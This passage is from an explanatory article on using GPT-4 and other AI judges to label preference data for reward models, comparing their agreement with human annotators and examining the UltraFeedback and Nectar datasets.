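GPT-4 agreed with a single annotator 59.7% of the time on average, slightly more often than the annotators agreed with one another. The difference is small given that each figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points. GPT-4 agreed with the majority much more often, and Cui and colleagues concluded that it reflects collective preferences better than individual ones.

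Cui and colleagues also reported how often each annotator agreed with the majority of the other two annotators and GPT-4. These figures ranged from 60.3% to 63.3%. They aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's 68.6%, because the majority was made up of different judges. The 68.6% may also cover slightly easier pairs, because Cui and colleagues may have dropped pairs on which all three annotators gave different answers, as they did in a later analysis.

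Ties account for some of the disagreement. On Evol-Instruct, one of the test sets, the annotators' majority verdict was a tie on 17.6% of pairs. GPT-4 declared a tie on 8.8%, and Claude 3 Sonnet, which the researchers added as a second judge, on only 1.4%. Claude 3 Sonnet therefore had to disagree with the majority on at least 16% of these pairs. Such disagreements count fully against the judge, though they may not matter to a developer who plans to discard ties before training.

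Only a quarter of the 400 pairs came from UltraFeedback, so the check is better evidence about how well GPT-4 judged chat responses in 2023 and 2024 than about the quality of UltraFeedback's labels.

### Why a judge can match the majority better than a person does

A judge will usually agree with a majority more often than with a single annotator, because one person's label includes individual tastes and slips that a vote partly cancels out. Suppose that on every pair 70% of people prefer the same response and nobody declares a tie. The majority of three random people then favors the more popular response

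$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 78.4\%$$

of the time. The table compares another random person with two imaginary judges.

| Labeler | Agreement with one person | Agreement with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 58% | 61% |
| Judge that picks the more popular response 80% of the time | 62% | 67% |
| Judge that always picks the more popular response | 70% | 78% |

The first judge picks the less popular response on one pair in five, but it still agrees with people more often than they agree with each other. A random person picks the more popular response 70% of the time, so any judge that picks it more often than that will beat the human agreement rate. Such a judge may still make many mistakes.

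Comparing a judge's agreement with the majority to the agreement between two people is even less fair. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. Two people agreed 56.0% of the time, while the AI judge matched the majority 72.0% of the time. A fairer test leaves out one annotator, then compares both that person and the judge with the remaining annotators. The judge agreed with the remaining annotators at least as often as the excluded person did in 84.1% of these comparisons, so its advantage here didn't come only from the unfair comparison.

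In other cases, the advantage disappears. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) had five AI judges score answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, with three human raters per answer. One criterion was whether the answer met checkable requirements of the task. On this criterion, the judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.418 with a single rater's, lower than the 0.474 between two raters. Their correlation with the mean of the three raters was higher, at 0.519.

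The judges fell further short of human agreement on criteria that depend more on the rater's judgment. For language acceptability, their correlation with a single rater was 58% as high as the correlation between two people. It was 66% as high for hallucinations, or invented content, and 88% as high for the checkable requirements. Comparing a judge to an average is also a problem for preference pairs, though the percentages may differ there because these come from scores for single answers.

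### Measurements with newer judges

Newer judges don't consistently agree with people more than GPT-4 did in 2023. Agreement still depends heavily on the task, the pairs, and the reference labels. It can be very high when the answer is nearly checkable. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), the task was to score whether two entries refer to the same thing. Two annotators had a kappa of 0.90 with each other, and Claude Opus 4.7 had one of 0.87 with their average.

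Judging social behavior is harder. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked annotators and AI judges whether chatbot replies broke rules against behavior such as flattery or pretending to have a human life. They had two people label each of 180 replies and compared each judge with single annotators, which is the fair comparison. All three judges agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other. The gap was widest on some of the subtler rules. Two people agreed 90.0% of the time on whether a reply was flattering, while the judges agreed with them 65–70% of the time.

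*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of AI caregiver agents, reports the closest recent parallel to UltraFeedback's check, also with 400 comparisons, three annotators per comparison and three possible labels. The label derived from an AI judge's scores matched the human majority 81.3% of the time, compared with 68.6% for GPT-4 on UltraFeedback's pairs. The higher figure may reflect a better judge, responses that were easier to tell apart, or both.

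Agreement on the research plans was among the lowest. Goel and colleagues had three experts compare each of 100 pairs of plans and allowed 45 minutes per comparison.

| Task and judge | Reference | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behavior, two people | Each other | 86.7% | 0.73 |
| Social behavior, Claude Opus 4.6 | Single annotators | 82.2% | 0.65 |
| Social behavior, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Single annotators | 79.4% | 0.59 |
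| Social behavior, GPT-5.4 | Single annotators | 71.7% | 0.44 |
| Caregiver agents, AI-derived label | Majority of three | 81.3% | 0.64 |
| Research plans, GPT-5-Thinking | Majority of three experts | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Research plans, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Majority of three experts | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Research plans, Claude 4 Sonnet | Majority of three experts | 50.0% | 0.08 |

Claude 4 Sonnet did no better than chance at picking the plan the experts preferred. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, but the experts preferred the trained model's plan 70.0% of the time overall, so always choosing that plan would have come close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's result. With margins of error of 9 to 11 points, the sample is too small to settle which of the top two judges is better. A majority vote of all three judges agreed with the experts 69.2% of the time, less often than GPT-5-Thinking alone.

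AI judges can share preferences that people don't, so developers can't use agreement between judges in place of checking them against people. On 2,430 pairs of answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, Mukherjee and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.445 between two AI judges, but only 0.128 between a judge and people.

### Agreement when people are unanimous

Some disagreement with a judge is unavoidable because people disagree among themselves. To separate this from the judge's own errors, researchers can group items by how many annotators gave the same label. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) did this with chatbot turns, each labeled by five people. One version of the paper's AI judge answered yes or no, and another gave a score from 1 to 5.

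| Annotators who gave the most common label | Yes-or-no judge | 1-to-5 judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 75.5% | 34% |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% |
| 5 of 5 | 93% | 63% |

The two judges' agreement rates aren't comparable, because random guessing matches people's choices much more often with two options than with five. But both judges agreed with people far more often when people agreed with each other. If the same is true of preference pairs, any judge will appear unreliable on a dataset full of close calls.

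All five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the items. Even there, the yes-or-no judge gave a different answer 7% of the time, and human disagreement can't explain those cases. (Agreement rates alone can't show who is right when a judge and people differ, even if the people are unanimous.)

### The ceiling on reward model accuracy

Human disagreement also limits a reward model's pairwise accuracy, since even a model that always scores the more popular response higher can't match the people who prefer the other one. The highest possible accuracy on single human labels is the average of $p$ over the test pairs, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer the more popular response in a pair. This limit comes from the test labels, so it is the same whether the model was trained on human or AI labels.

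Most datasets have only one label per pair, which makes $p$ impossible to observe directly. However, a smaller check of how often two annotators agree puts limits on the ceiling. Two random people agree on a pair with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If $a$ is the average of this over all pairs, without ties, then

$$a \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}\right).$$

The ceiling is at the upper limit if people split in the same proportion on every pair, and at the lower limit if they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest.

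Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on 73% of summary pairs, so the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting one person's choices is between 73% and 84%. The reward model that Lee and colleagues trained on human labels reached 79.3% on summaries, so it may have had little room to improve. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different groups of people and perhaps different pairs.

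When each pair has several labels, researchers can estimate the ceiling more directly from the average share of annotators who sided with the majority. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI-generated graphic designs, which five professional designers compared on criteria such as typography and color. The estimated ceiling was 74.1%, and a small model trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%.

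The real ceiling is probably lower than 74.1%, because a small panel tends to look more united than the population it comes from. If five designers each chose by flipping a coin, on average 69% of them would still be in the majority, although nobody could predict a new designer's choice more than half the time. The trained model may therefore be less than 13 points below the real ceiling.

The highest accuracy a model can reach is higher on majority labels than on single labels. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, two people agreed 56.0% of the time, which implies a ceiling of at most 67% on single labels, and the majority label received 65.2% of the votes on average. The AI judge's 72.0% agreement is above both figures because the researchers compared it with majority votes. Collecting several labels per test pair therefore helps developers see a reward model's own errors more clearly, but it costs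 several times as much. Keeping only unanimous pairs removes the close calls on which reward models are most likely to differ.

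## Who is right when a judge and annotators disagree

An AI judge and an annotator may label a pair differently because one made a mistake or because they applied different standards. A label can be correct in at least four senses. It can match a checkable fact, the rater's own taste, the user's wishes, or what informed people would conclude on reflection.

Suppose a user writes, "Which is farther north, Rome or New York? Just the name, please." Response A is "New York." Response B is "Rome, by about one degree of latitude, although New York has colder winters."

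| Standard | Better response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | B | Rome is at about 42° north, New York at about 41° |
| Rater's own taste | Either | A rater who dislikes extra detail may prefer A |
| User's wishes, as stated | A | The user asked for just the name |
| Informed people, on reflection | B | The user presumably cares more about the answer than its length |

The label records only which response the annotator preferred. One annotator may pick A because it gives just the name, as requested, while another may pick it because they believe New York is farther north. Only the second annotator has made a factual mistake, but both produce the same label.

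Which standard applies depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. In "extension", annotators stand in for developers who lack the time to label everything, so developers can overrule any label they disagree with. In "evidence", annotators inform developers about the facts or about what a community thinks. In "authority", a representative group settles a question much as a legislature would, and developers should accept its decision even if they would have chosen differently.

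The appropriate role depends on the question. Coyne recommends extension for a chatbot's tone, evidence about facts for a medication dose, evidence about community views for offensive language, and authority for whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. An AI judge can extend developers' judgment by applying principles they wrote, and it can supply evidence from its training text about how people use words like "harmful". It has a much weaker claim to authority because it isn't a member of the public. It would come closest by applying principles that a representative group had chosen.

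### Questions with a checkable answer

Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgments differed from those of three student annotators on coding, math and logic. GPT-4 declared fewer ties than the annotators did and more losses for the researchers' own model. The researchers then had an expert work out the correct answer to each question. A model won if only its answer was right, and the two models tied if both were right or both were wrong.

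By this standard, the researchers' model won 42.1% of the comparisons, tied 26.3% and lost 31.6%. These figures were closer to the annotators' verdicts than to GPT-4's. But the test was probably small, since the percentages match 8 wins, 5 ties and 6 losses in 19 comparisons, or a multiple of those counts. It also compared only totals, and two labelers can have the same totals while disagreeing about many individual pairs.

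Annotators may do worse on harder questions. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) argues that crowdworkers lack the time or expertise to check a difficult proof or program, so they may favor the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. The paper proposes that a judge consider first whether a response follows instructions, then whether it is correct, and then its style. Applied strictly, this order would favor "New York" in the invented pair, a choice few people would accept. The benchmark itself focuses on correctness.

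JudgeBench uses difficult questions that GPT-4o answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Each of its 350 pairs contains one right and one wrong answer. Because the same model wrote both, their style gives little indication of which is right. Judges see each pair in both orders and get no credit if their two verdicts contradict each other, so a judge that guessed at random would score 25%.

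| Judge | All pairs | Coding pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 92.9% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 70.6% | 83.3% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9% | 100% |

The best scores came from models trained to reason at length before answering, and o3-mini gained ten points from more reasoning alone. Judging ability also tracked problem-solving ability. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the underlying questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.6%, both close to their scores as judges. The match was looser within individual subjects. Claude solved 88.1% of the coding problems but judged only 64.3% of the coding pairs correctly. Its overall judging score dropped to 44.8% on pairs made from its own answers, which is a reason for developers to be cautious about having a model label its own responses.

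Current judges probably do considerably better than those in the table, since judging ability tracks solving ability and models have become much better at math and coding since early 2025. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) trained two judges with a reward for sound reasoning as well as for the right verdict, and the added reward improved both by more than 7% on JudgeBench. Newer scores may not be comparable with those in the table, though. *JudgePanel* (2026) used 620 pairs, which equals the original 350 plus the 270 that Tan and colleagues made from Claude's answers. All five judges that Tan and colleagues tried on both sets did worse on the Claude pairs.

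### What annotators miss

JudgeBench compares judges with the truth, but it doesn't measure how well annotators do. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested annotators in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They prompted models to write in different styles and had crowdworkers mark the errors. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

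| Style of the response | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Of these three styles, the researchers found the most errors in the assertive one, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. Crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up, but their pay suggests they typically spent only a few minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error. The researchers' counts may be biased because they knew what they were testing, but only a very large bias would explain a 22-point gap.

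Preference labels probably miss even more errors, because nobody tells the labeler to look for them. When other annotators gave the responses an overall score, refusing a reasonable request lowered it far more than a factual error did. Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, although Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell whether confident wording raised the scores or better responses seemed more confident.

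AI judges can be swayed in a similar way. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) had judges accept or reject answers to factual questions, of which only 35.6% were correct. Qwen3-8B accepted 63.8% of the answers when it saw them alone and 93.6% when it also saw the reasoning behind them. Its accuracy fell from 54.6% to 41.2%, and Llama 3 70B's fell from 56.2% to 47.2%. Stronger judges may be harder to mislead.

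Developers can find out who is right in their own data by having someone recheck the disputed items. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) rechecked answers that had counted as model errors. The annotators were wrong in 10 of 35 cases for o3-mini and 13 of 31 for GPT-4o. In a few others, both sides were wrong. The human labels were right more often than not, but scoring the models against them considerably overstated the models' errors.

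The person who rechecks an item shouldn't know which label came from the model. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), experts relabeled disputed examples without seeing either label. Zheng and colleagues instead showed people GPT-4's judgment when it differed from their own. People called it reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their choice 34% of the time. Some may have noticed a mistake and others deferred to a persuasive explanation. Even a blind recheck of disputed items can't find errors that the judge and the annotators share.

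### Different annotators, different labels

When an AI judge and annotators disagree about taste, perhaps neither is wrong. Whether the judge looks right could then depend on which annotators the developer hired. Jha (2026) tested this in *Whose Gold?* with MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each of 10,461 comparisons.

The two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. To avoid resolving disagreements within either group, Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these. Their labels differed on 23.6% when cases where only one group declared a tie are included.

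These figures don't establish that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Suppose all four labelers came from one population in which 80% of people prefer the same response in every pair. Among comparisons where each group of two was unanimous, the groups would still choose opposite winners

$$\frac{2 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2^2}{0.8^4 + 0.2^4 + 2 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2^2} = 11\%$$

of the time. Chance alone could therefore produce a reversal rate like the one in MultiPref.

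Comparing the two groups with AI judges gives better evidence of a real difference between them. Three open-weight judges agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. If the groups differed only by chance, the judges should not consistently agree more with one of them. However, these figures exclude pairs on which the judge's verdict changed with the order of the responses. With those pairs included, the gap was only 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two judges it was no longer clearly different from zero. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned crowd preferences from their own training data, but didn't test this.

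Both groups' labels ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order. That is only mildly reassuring, since Jha estimates that switching groups would change the order of a ten-model ranking 86% of the time. A reward model also learns from individual pairs rather than a ranking. Random differences between the groups' labels will partly cancel out over a large dataset, but systematic differences will make the reward model learn the preferences of whichever group the developer hired.

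Some groups of people are also less reliable than others. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models and 165 crowdworkers with other human annotators on text classification. The models' agreement with those annotators closely tracked the annotators' agreement with one another, while the crowdworkers' agreement with them was consistently lower. A judge can thus agree with one group of people more than another group does.

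### Seeing the same qualities but weighing them differently

Two raters can agree that one response is more detailed and the other is clearer, yet prefer different responses. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, separated what judges see from how they weigh it. They had 21 AI judges choose the better response in 50,013 pairs and compare the two on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness. They then fitted a formula for each judge's overall choices:

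$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(b + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}),$$

where $\mathbf{d}$ records which response has more of each attribute, $\mathbf{w}$ contains the judge's weights, and $b$ is a constant.

Suppose A is more detailed, B is clearer, and $b$ is zero. A judge with a weight of 1.0 on detail and 0.5 on clarity would choose A with probability $\sigma(1.0 - 0.5) = 62\%$. Swapping the weights reduces the probability to 38%, although the judge sees the same qualities.

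Real judges often disagreed in this way. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time about which response had more of a given attribute. This figure covers 19 judges, leaving out two others with severe position bias, and counts only attribute verdicts that stayed the same when the responses were shown in the opposite order. In one case, the judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans. All 19 found one plan more specific, and all 18 with a consistent verdict found the other more insightful.

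Average agreement was high, but judges agreed less often about facts. When they chose different winners, they agreed only 64.2% of the time on which response was more factually accurate and 66.0% on which had the more correct final answer. Developers therefore can't assume that a disagreement is only about priorities. In a very small test with seven human raters and 21 cases that the researchers had selected for disagreement, the raters also agreed more often on attribute comparisons (92.8%) than on overall choices (57.6%).

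A developer may be able to keep a judge that identifies the right qualities but weighs them differently from the people the developer wants to match. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's verdicts on individual attributes and fitted new weights to reference labels. Average accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and every judge improved. With 256 labels per data source, reweighting worked better than fine-tuning for all four judges they compared. But the reference labels came from people, AI judges and benchmarks, so the gain doesn't measure how much the judges' agreement with people improved. Reweighting also can't correct a judge that is wrong about which response is accurate.

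### Predicting how people split

When people are divided, a majority label leaves out the minority, while a soft label could represent both. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can predict the split in labels for hate speech, emotions in online posts, and preferences between chatbot responses.

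In 92.5% of comparisons on randomly chosen items, asking a model what share of annotators would choose a label gave a more accurate estimate than sampling ten answers and counting them. Sampling was better at predicting the majority's choice, so a method that improves a judge's agreement rate may make the judge worse at predicting disagreement.

On items that strongly divided people, models trained to reason on problems with definite answers predicted the split better than comparable ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons. Prompting ordinary models to reason first, however, usually helped. In a sample of 40 items, the reasoning-trained models mostly reasoned as if everyone would apply the labeling instructions the same way. The judges that did best on JudgeBench were of this kind and could have the same weakness, although the models tested date from early 2025.

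The results for chatbot preferences were all poor. On the most divided pairs, the best prompted model's predictions were off by 18 percentage points on average. The minority share in those pairs was always between a third and a half, so always guessing 50% would have been off by at most 17 points. A small model trained on human labels was off by only 9 points, but it may have learned little more than to guess near 50%. On randomly chosen pairs, its predictions had almost no correlation with how much people disagreed. A judge's 60% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of people who would agree.

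### Expert and AI judgment on executive decisions

Business decisions often have professional standards but no single correct answer. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 business experts write 413 questions based on real cases and evaluate answers from six models. Two experts evaluated each answer, and the evaluations took more than 4,000 hours in total. The researchers then had DeepSeek V4-Pro do the same evaluations.

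The AI judge's rankings agreed with an expert's more closely than two experts' rankings agreed with each other. The average correlation was 0.47 between the judge and an expert and 0.34 between two experts, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The judge also put the six models in the same overall order as the experts did, but it exaggerated the differences between them. On a five-point scale, it gave the strongest model 4.54 and the weakest 2.72, while the experts gave them 4.14 and 3.04.

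The judge's higher correlation is more likely to come from its rankings containing less random variation than one expert's than from its more extreme scores, as Arnal and colleagues argue. Their explanation is incomplete because stretching scores doesn't change their order, and these correlations depend only on order. The judge is therefore useful for deciding which of two answers experts in general would prefer, but its exaggerated scores make it less trustworthy for deciding by how much. The exaggeration would matter most to a developer who turned score differences into soft labels or used the scores directly as rewards.

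### Do human labels define the target or measure it?

On one view, human labels define what a reward model should learn, so a judge that disagrees with them is wrong by definition. This is most convincing for taste and values. If people prefer a warmer tone, no fact could show that they are mistaken, and a developer who "corrects" their labels is substituting another preference. Legitimacy is another argument for this view on politically contested questions, since a company shouldn't decide for everyone what the people affected could decide for themselves.

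A dataset's labels are an imperfect record of people's preferences. They are usually quick choices by one or two paid workers, and many would be different if other workers had made them. An annotator who misses an invented fact probably didn't want to reward it. Most annotators also can't claim to represent the public. InstructGPT's researchers selected labelers partly for agreeing with them, and Coyne points out that this undermines the independence labelers would need to make that claim.

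On the opposing view, each human label is one noisy measurement that a developer can check and combine with others. Evidence that crowdworkers overlook errors in confident text strongly supports this view. If an expert or a capable judge can verify the answer, training on a label known to be wrong makes little sense.

Whether the judge or the annotators are right depends on what the label is meant to measure. A math answer can be checked against the correct solution, but the only standard for tone is what some group of people prefers, so a judge's verdict on tone is useful only insofar as it predicts that preference. Treating every disagreement as noise also risks ignoring a minority that consistently wants something different. And a judge may repeat the same errors across thousands of labels, so replacing human labels with AI labels can exchange random mistakes for systematic ones.

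The measurement view is more accurate about individual labels, but the other view is right that people's preferences set the target where no independent fact does. In practice, this means settling factual disputes by checking the answer, and disputes about taste by asking more people whose preferences matter. Coyne therefore recommends separate labeling processes for different qualities, but acknowledges that someone still has to decide how much each quality counts. That decision is unavoidable because a reward model has to combine accuracy, tone and everything else into a single score.

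## UltraFeedback, Nectar and other preference datasets labeled by GPT-4

GPT-4 scores four aspects of each response in UltraFeedback, and the response with the highest average is preferred. Cui and colleagues released the dataset in 2023, when most open preference data was small or limited to a single task. It became a standard training set for open chatbots, and researchers still use it in 2026.

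### Prompts, responses and scores

UltraFeedback's prompts come from six public collections. Cui and colleagues took 20,000 from ShareGPT, where people post their ChatGPT conversations, and 10,000 each from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, two sets of AI-written instructions. They also took a wide range of standard language tasks from FLAN, and added questions from TruthfulQA and FalseQA that can lead a model to repeat a common falsehood or accept a false premise. After they removed 48 prompts that overlapped with their test sets, 63,967 remained.

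For each prompt, UltraFeedback picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to weak models such as Alpaca-7B. The pool included several sizes of the same model, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Models from one family tend to write alike, so including good and bad members of a family makes it harder for a reward model to use writing style as a sign of quality. Each model also got a randomly chosen instruction, such as to admit uncertainty, which made the responses more varied.

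GPT-4 then scored the 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Honesty here means expressing uncertainty when the model doesn't know the answer. GPT-4 scored all four responses to a prompt together, using a written standard for each score, and gave a reason for every score. For a prompt about when to take vitamin D supplements, it gave Falcon-40B's answer a 3 on instruction-following and its own answer a 4, commenting that both lacked detail. It gave the answers from Llama 2 70B and UltraLM-13B a 5 each.

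In a separate step, GPT-4 critiqued each response individually, suggesting improvements and giving an overall score from 1 to 10. Every response therefore has two measures of overall quality, the average of its four aspect scores and its critique score. Later users of the dataset had to choose between them.

### From four scores to preference pairs

The invented scores below show how this works for one prompt.

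| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average | Critique score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4.00 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 7 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.50 | 10 |

Four responses make six pairs. By average score, A beats the other three, and B and C both beat D. B and C tie, even though B has a serious factual error and C has no serious fault, because the average gives truthfulness no more weight than the other aspects. (D's critique score of 10 is a mistake of a kind explained below.)

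The full dataset could yield 383,802 pairs, but Cui and colleagues count 340,025. The missing 11% are probably ties.

They used these pairs to train a reward model, UltraRM, with a loss that takes the size of each gap into account:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big).$$

The margin $m$ is the difference between the two average scores, rescaled to be at most 1. Suppose $m$ is the difference divided by 4, the largest possible gap, and the reward model currently scores the winner of each pair 1.0 higher than the loser. The loss would be 0.31 without a margin. With the margin, it is 0.37 for A over B and 0.50 for A over D, so training pushes harder to separate A from D than A from B.

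The margin loss always pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, even when the averages differ by only 0.25, a single point on one aspect. A soft label near 0.5 can instead pull the two scores together.

### The Zephyr version and its errors

Most people know UltraFeedback through a smaller version made for Zephyr-7B, a chatbot from a team at Hugging Face. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, kept one pair of responses per prompt, with the highest-scoring response as the winner and one of the other three, chosen at random, as the loser. Always using the worst response as the loser would have made the pairs easier and less varied. This version has about 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

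Zephyr's results probably contributed a lot to UltraFeedback's popularity. The team trained the model on the dataset's preference pairs with direct preference optimization, without human labels. It scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 70B Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback.

Argilla, a data annotation company, then noticed while browsing the data that some responses had the highest possible overall score, 10, but a very negative critique. The company reported the bug and traced it to about 2,000 examples. Tunstall and colleagues describe the winner in each pair as the response with the highest mean score, but Argilla found that the pairs used the critique score instead, which let the errors into Zephyr's training data. In the invented example, choosing by critique score would make D the winner.

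Argilla rebuilt the pairs using the average of the four aspect scores, and the winner changed for about half of the prompts. The 2,000 examples with faulty 10s explain little of this, since they affect at most 3% of prompts. Ties probably explain some of the rest, but GPT-4 must also have ranked many responses differently in the two steps. The two measures gave the same winner about half of the time, compared with a quarter if they were unrelated, which is low consistency for one judge scoring the same responses.

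Changing half of the winners made little difference to the trained model. Argilla used Zephyr's recipe on the new pairs to train a model called Notus. It scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, slightly below Zephyr. On AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, it won 91.4% of comparisons, compared with 90.6% for Zephyr. Zephyr's figure has a standard error of about one point, so neither model is clearly better. Many of the new winners were probably close in quality to the ones they replaced. GPT-4 also judged both benchmarks, so people might have noticed differences that these scores don't capture.

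A second problem is that Cui and colleagues included every question from TruthfulQA, a popular test of truthfulness, so models trained on UltraFeedback have seen the test questions. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) pointed this out, and Argilla said it would remove those prompts from future releases. Cui and colleagues had checked for overlap with only three test sets and advised other researchers to check their own.

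*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) used a version of UltraFeedback with more than one pair per prompt, about 340,000 pairs in total. The paper calls UltraFeedback a "human-preference corpus", though GPT-4 labeled it. This mistake is easy to make once other people have repackaged the labels.

### Checking the labels with reward models

Later studies used reward models to check UltraFeedback's labels. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored the pairs in five open datasets with a reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and the human-labeled HelpSteer, the model scored the labeled winner higher in only 70–80% of pairs. They conclude that wrong labels are common. But the reward model can be wrong too, and a randomly chosen loser is often nearly as good as the winner, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the label is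 wrong. The model was also trained partly on UltraFeedback, so it may agree with some of that dataset's wrong labels.

*Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 random pairs. Two general reward models agreed with the labels at similar rates, 73.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2, which was not trained on UltraFeedback, and 74.6% for ArmoRM, which was. A scorer trained to recognize safe responses agreed only 45.2% of the time. The paper interprets this as a sign that the labels favor helpfulness when it conflicts with safety. That may be true, but 45.2% is only slightly below chance, and Cui and colleagues deliberately left out safety-oriented conversations. On most of these prompts, neither response is likely to be dangerous, so most of the labels contain no information about safety. A developer who needs a reward model to recognize unsafe responses has to add other data.

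### Nectar and the Starling reward models

Nectar, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released in November 2023, uses rankings instead of scores. It has 183,000 prompts, each with seven responses from models including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 ranked each set of seven together. Each ranking gives 21 pairs of responses, so the dataset has 3.8 million pairs in total.

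The Berkeley researchers found that GPT-4 tended to rank the first two responses in the prompt highest, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*. To counter this, they had GPT-4 compare the responses in pairs, in a random order, before it produced the full ranking. This takes less compute than repeating the whole ranking with the responses in a different order, but a single ranking doesn't show how much the order still affected the result.

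Devine (2024), in *Are You Sure?*, tested how stable such rankings are. He adapted Nectar's method to 2,714 prompts in 62 languages and had a newer version of GPT-4 rank each set of seven responses five times. He changed only the order of the responses and the order in which GPT-4 had to discuss them. Only 8.4% of top-ranked responses came first all five times, and 20.2% of bottom-ranked ones came last every time. Nectar's rankings may be more stable because its prompts are in English and its responses come from a wider range of models, but these figures are low enough to make any single ranking doubtful.

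One mistake in a ranking can also mislabel many pairs. If GPT-4 ranks the worst of seven responses first, six of the 21 pairs get the wrong label. Nectar's 3.8 million pairs therefore contain much less independent information than 3.8 million separate judgments would.

To use whole rankings, Zhu, Frick and colleagues, in *Starling-RM-34B*, replaced the loss for pairs with one for several responses at a time. The standard model for this extends Bradley-Terry. If $y_1$ is the top-ranked response and $y_7$ the lowest, the probability of the ranking is

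$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_7 \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{6} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{7} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

The first factor is the chance that the top response wins against all the others. The second is the chance that the runner-up wins among the remaining six, and so on. With two responses, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

Zhu and colleagues trained two reward models on Nectar, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, the larger model gave the response that users preferred a higher score 80.7% of the time, and the smaller model did so 76.2% of the time. They warn that their reward model probably shares GPT-4's preference for longer responses and certain formats.

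The smaller reward model then provided the rewards for training a policy, Starling-LM-7B-alpha, which started from the chatbot OpenChat 3.5. Zhu and colleagues' *Starling-LM-7B-alpha* reports that the MT-Bench score rose from 7.81 to 8.09 and the AlpacaEval win rate from 88.5% to 92.0%, while the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell from 64.3% to 63.9%. GPT-4 both ranked the training data and judged the two chat benchmarks, so the gains show that the responses improved by GPT-4's standards but are weaker evidence that people would prefer them.

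### A newer judge and a human-labeled dataset

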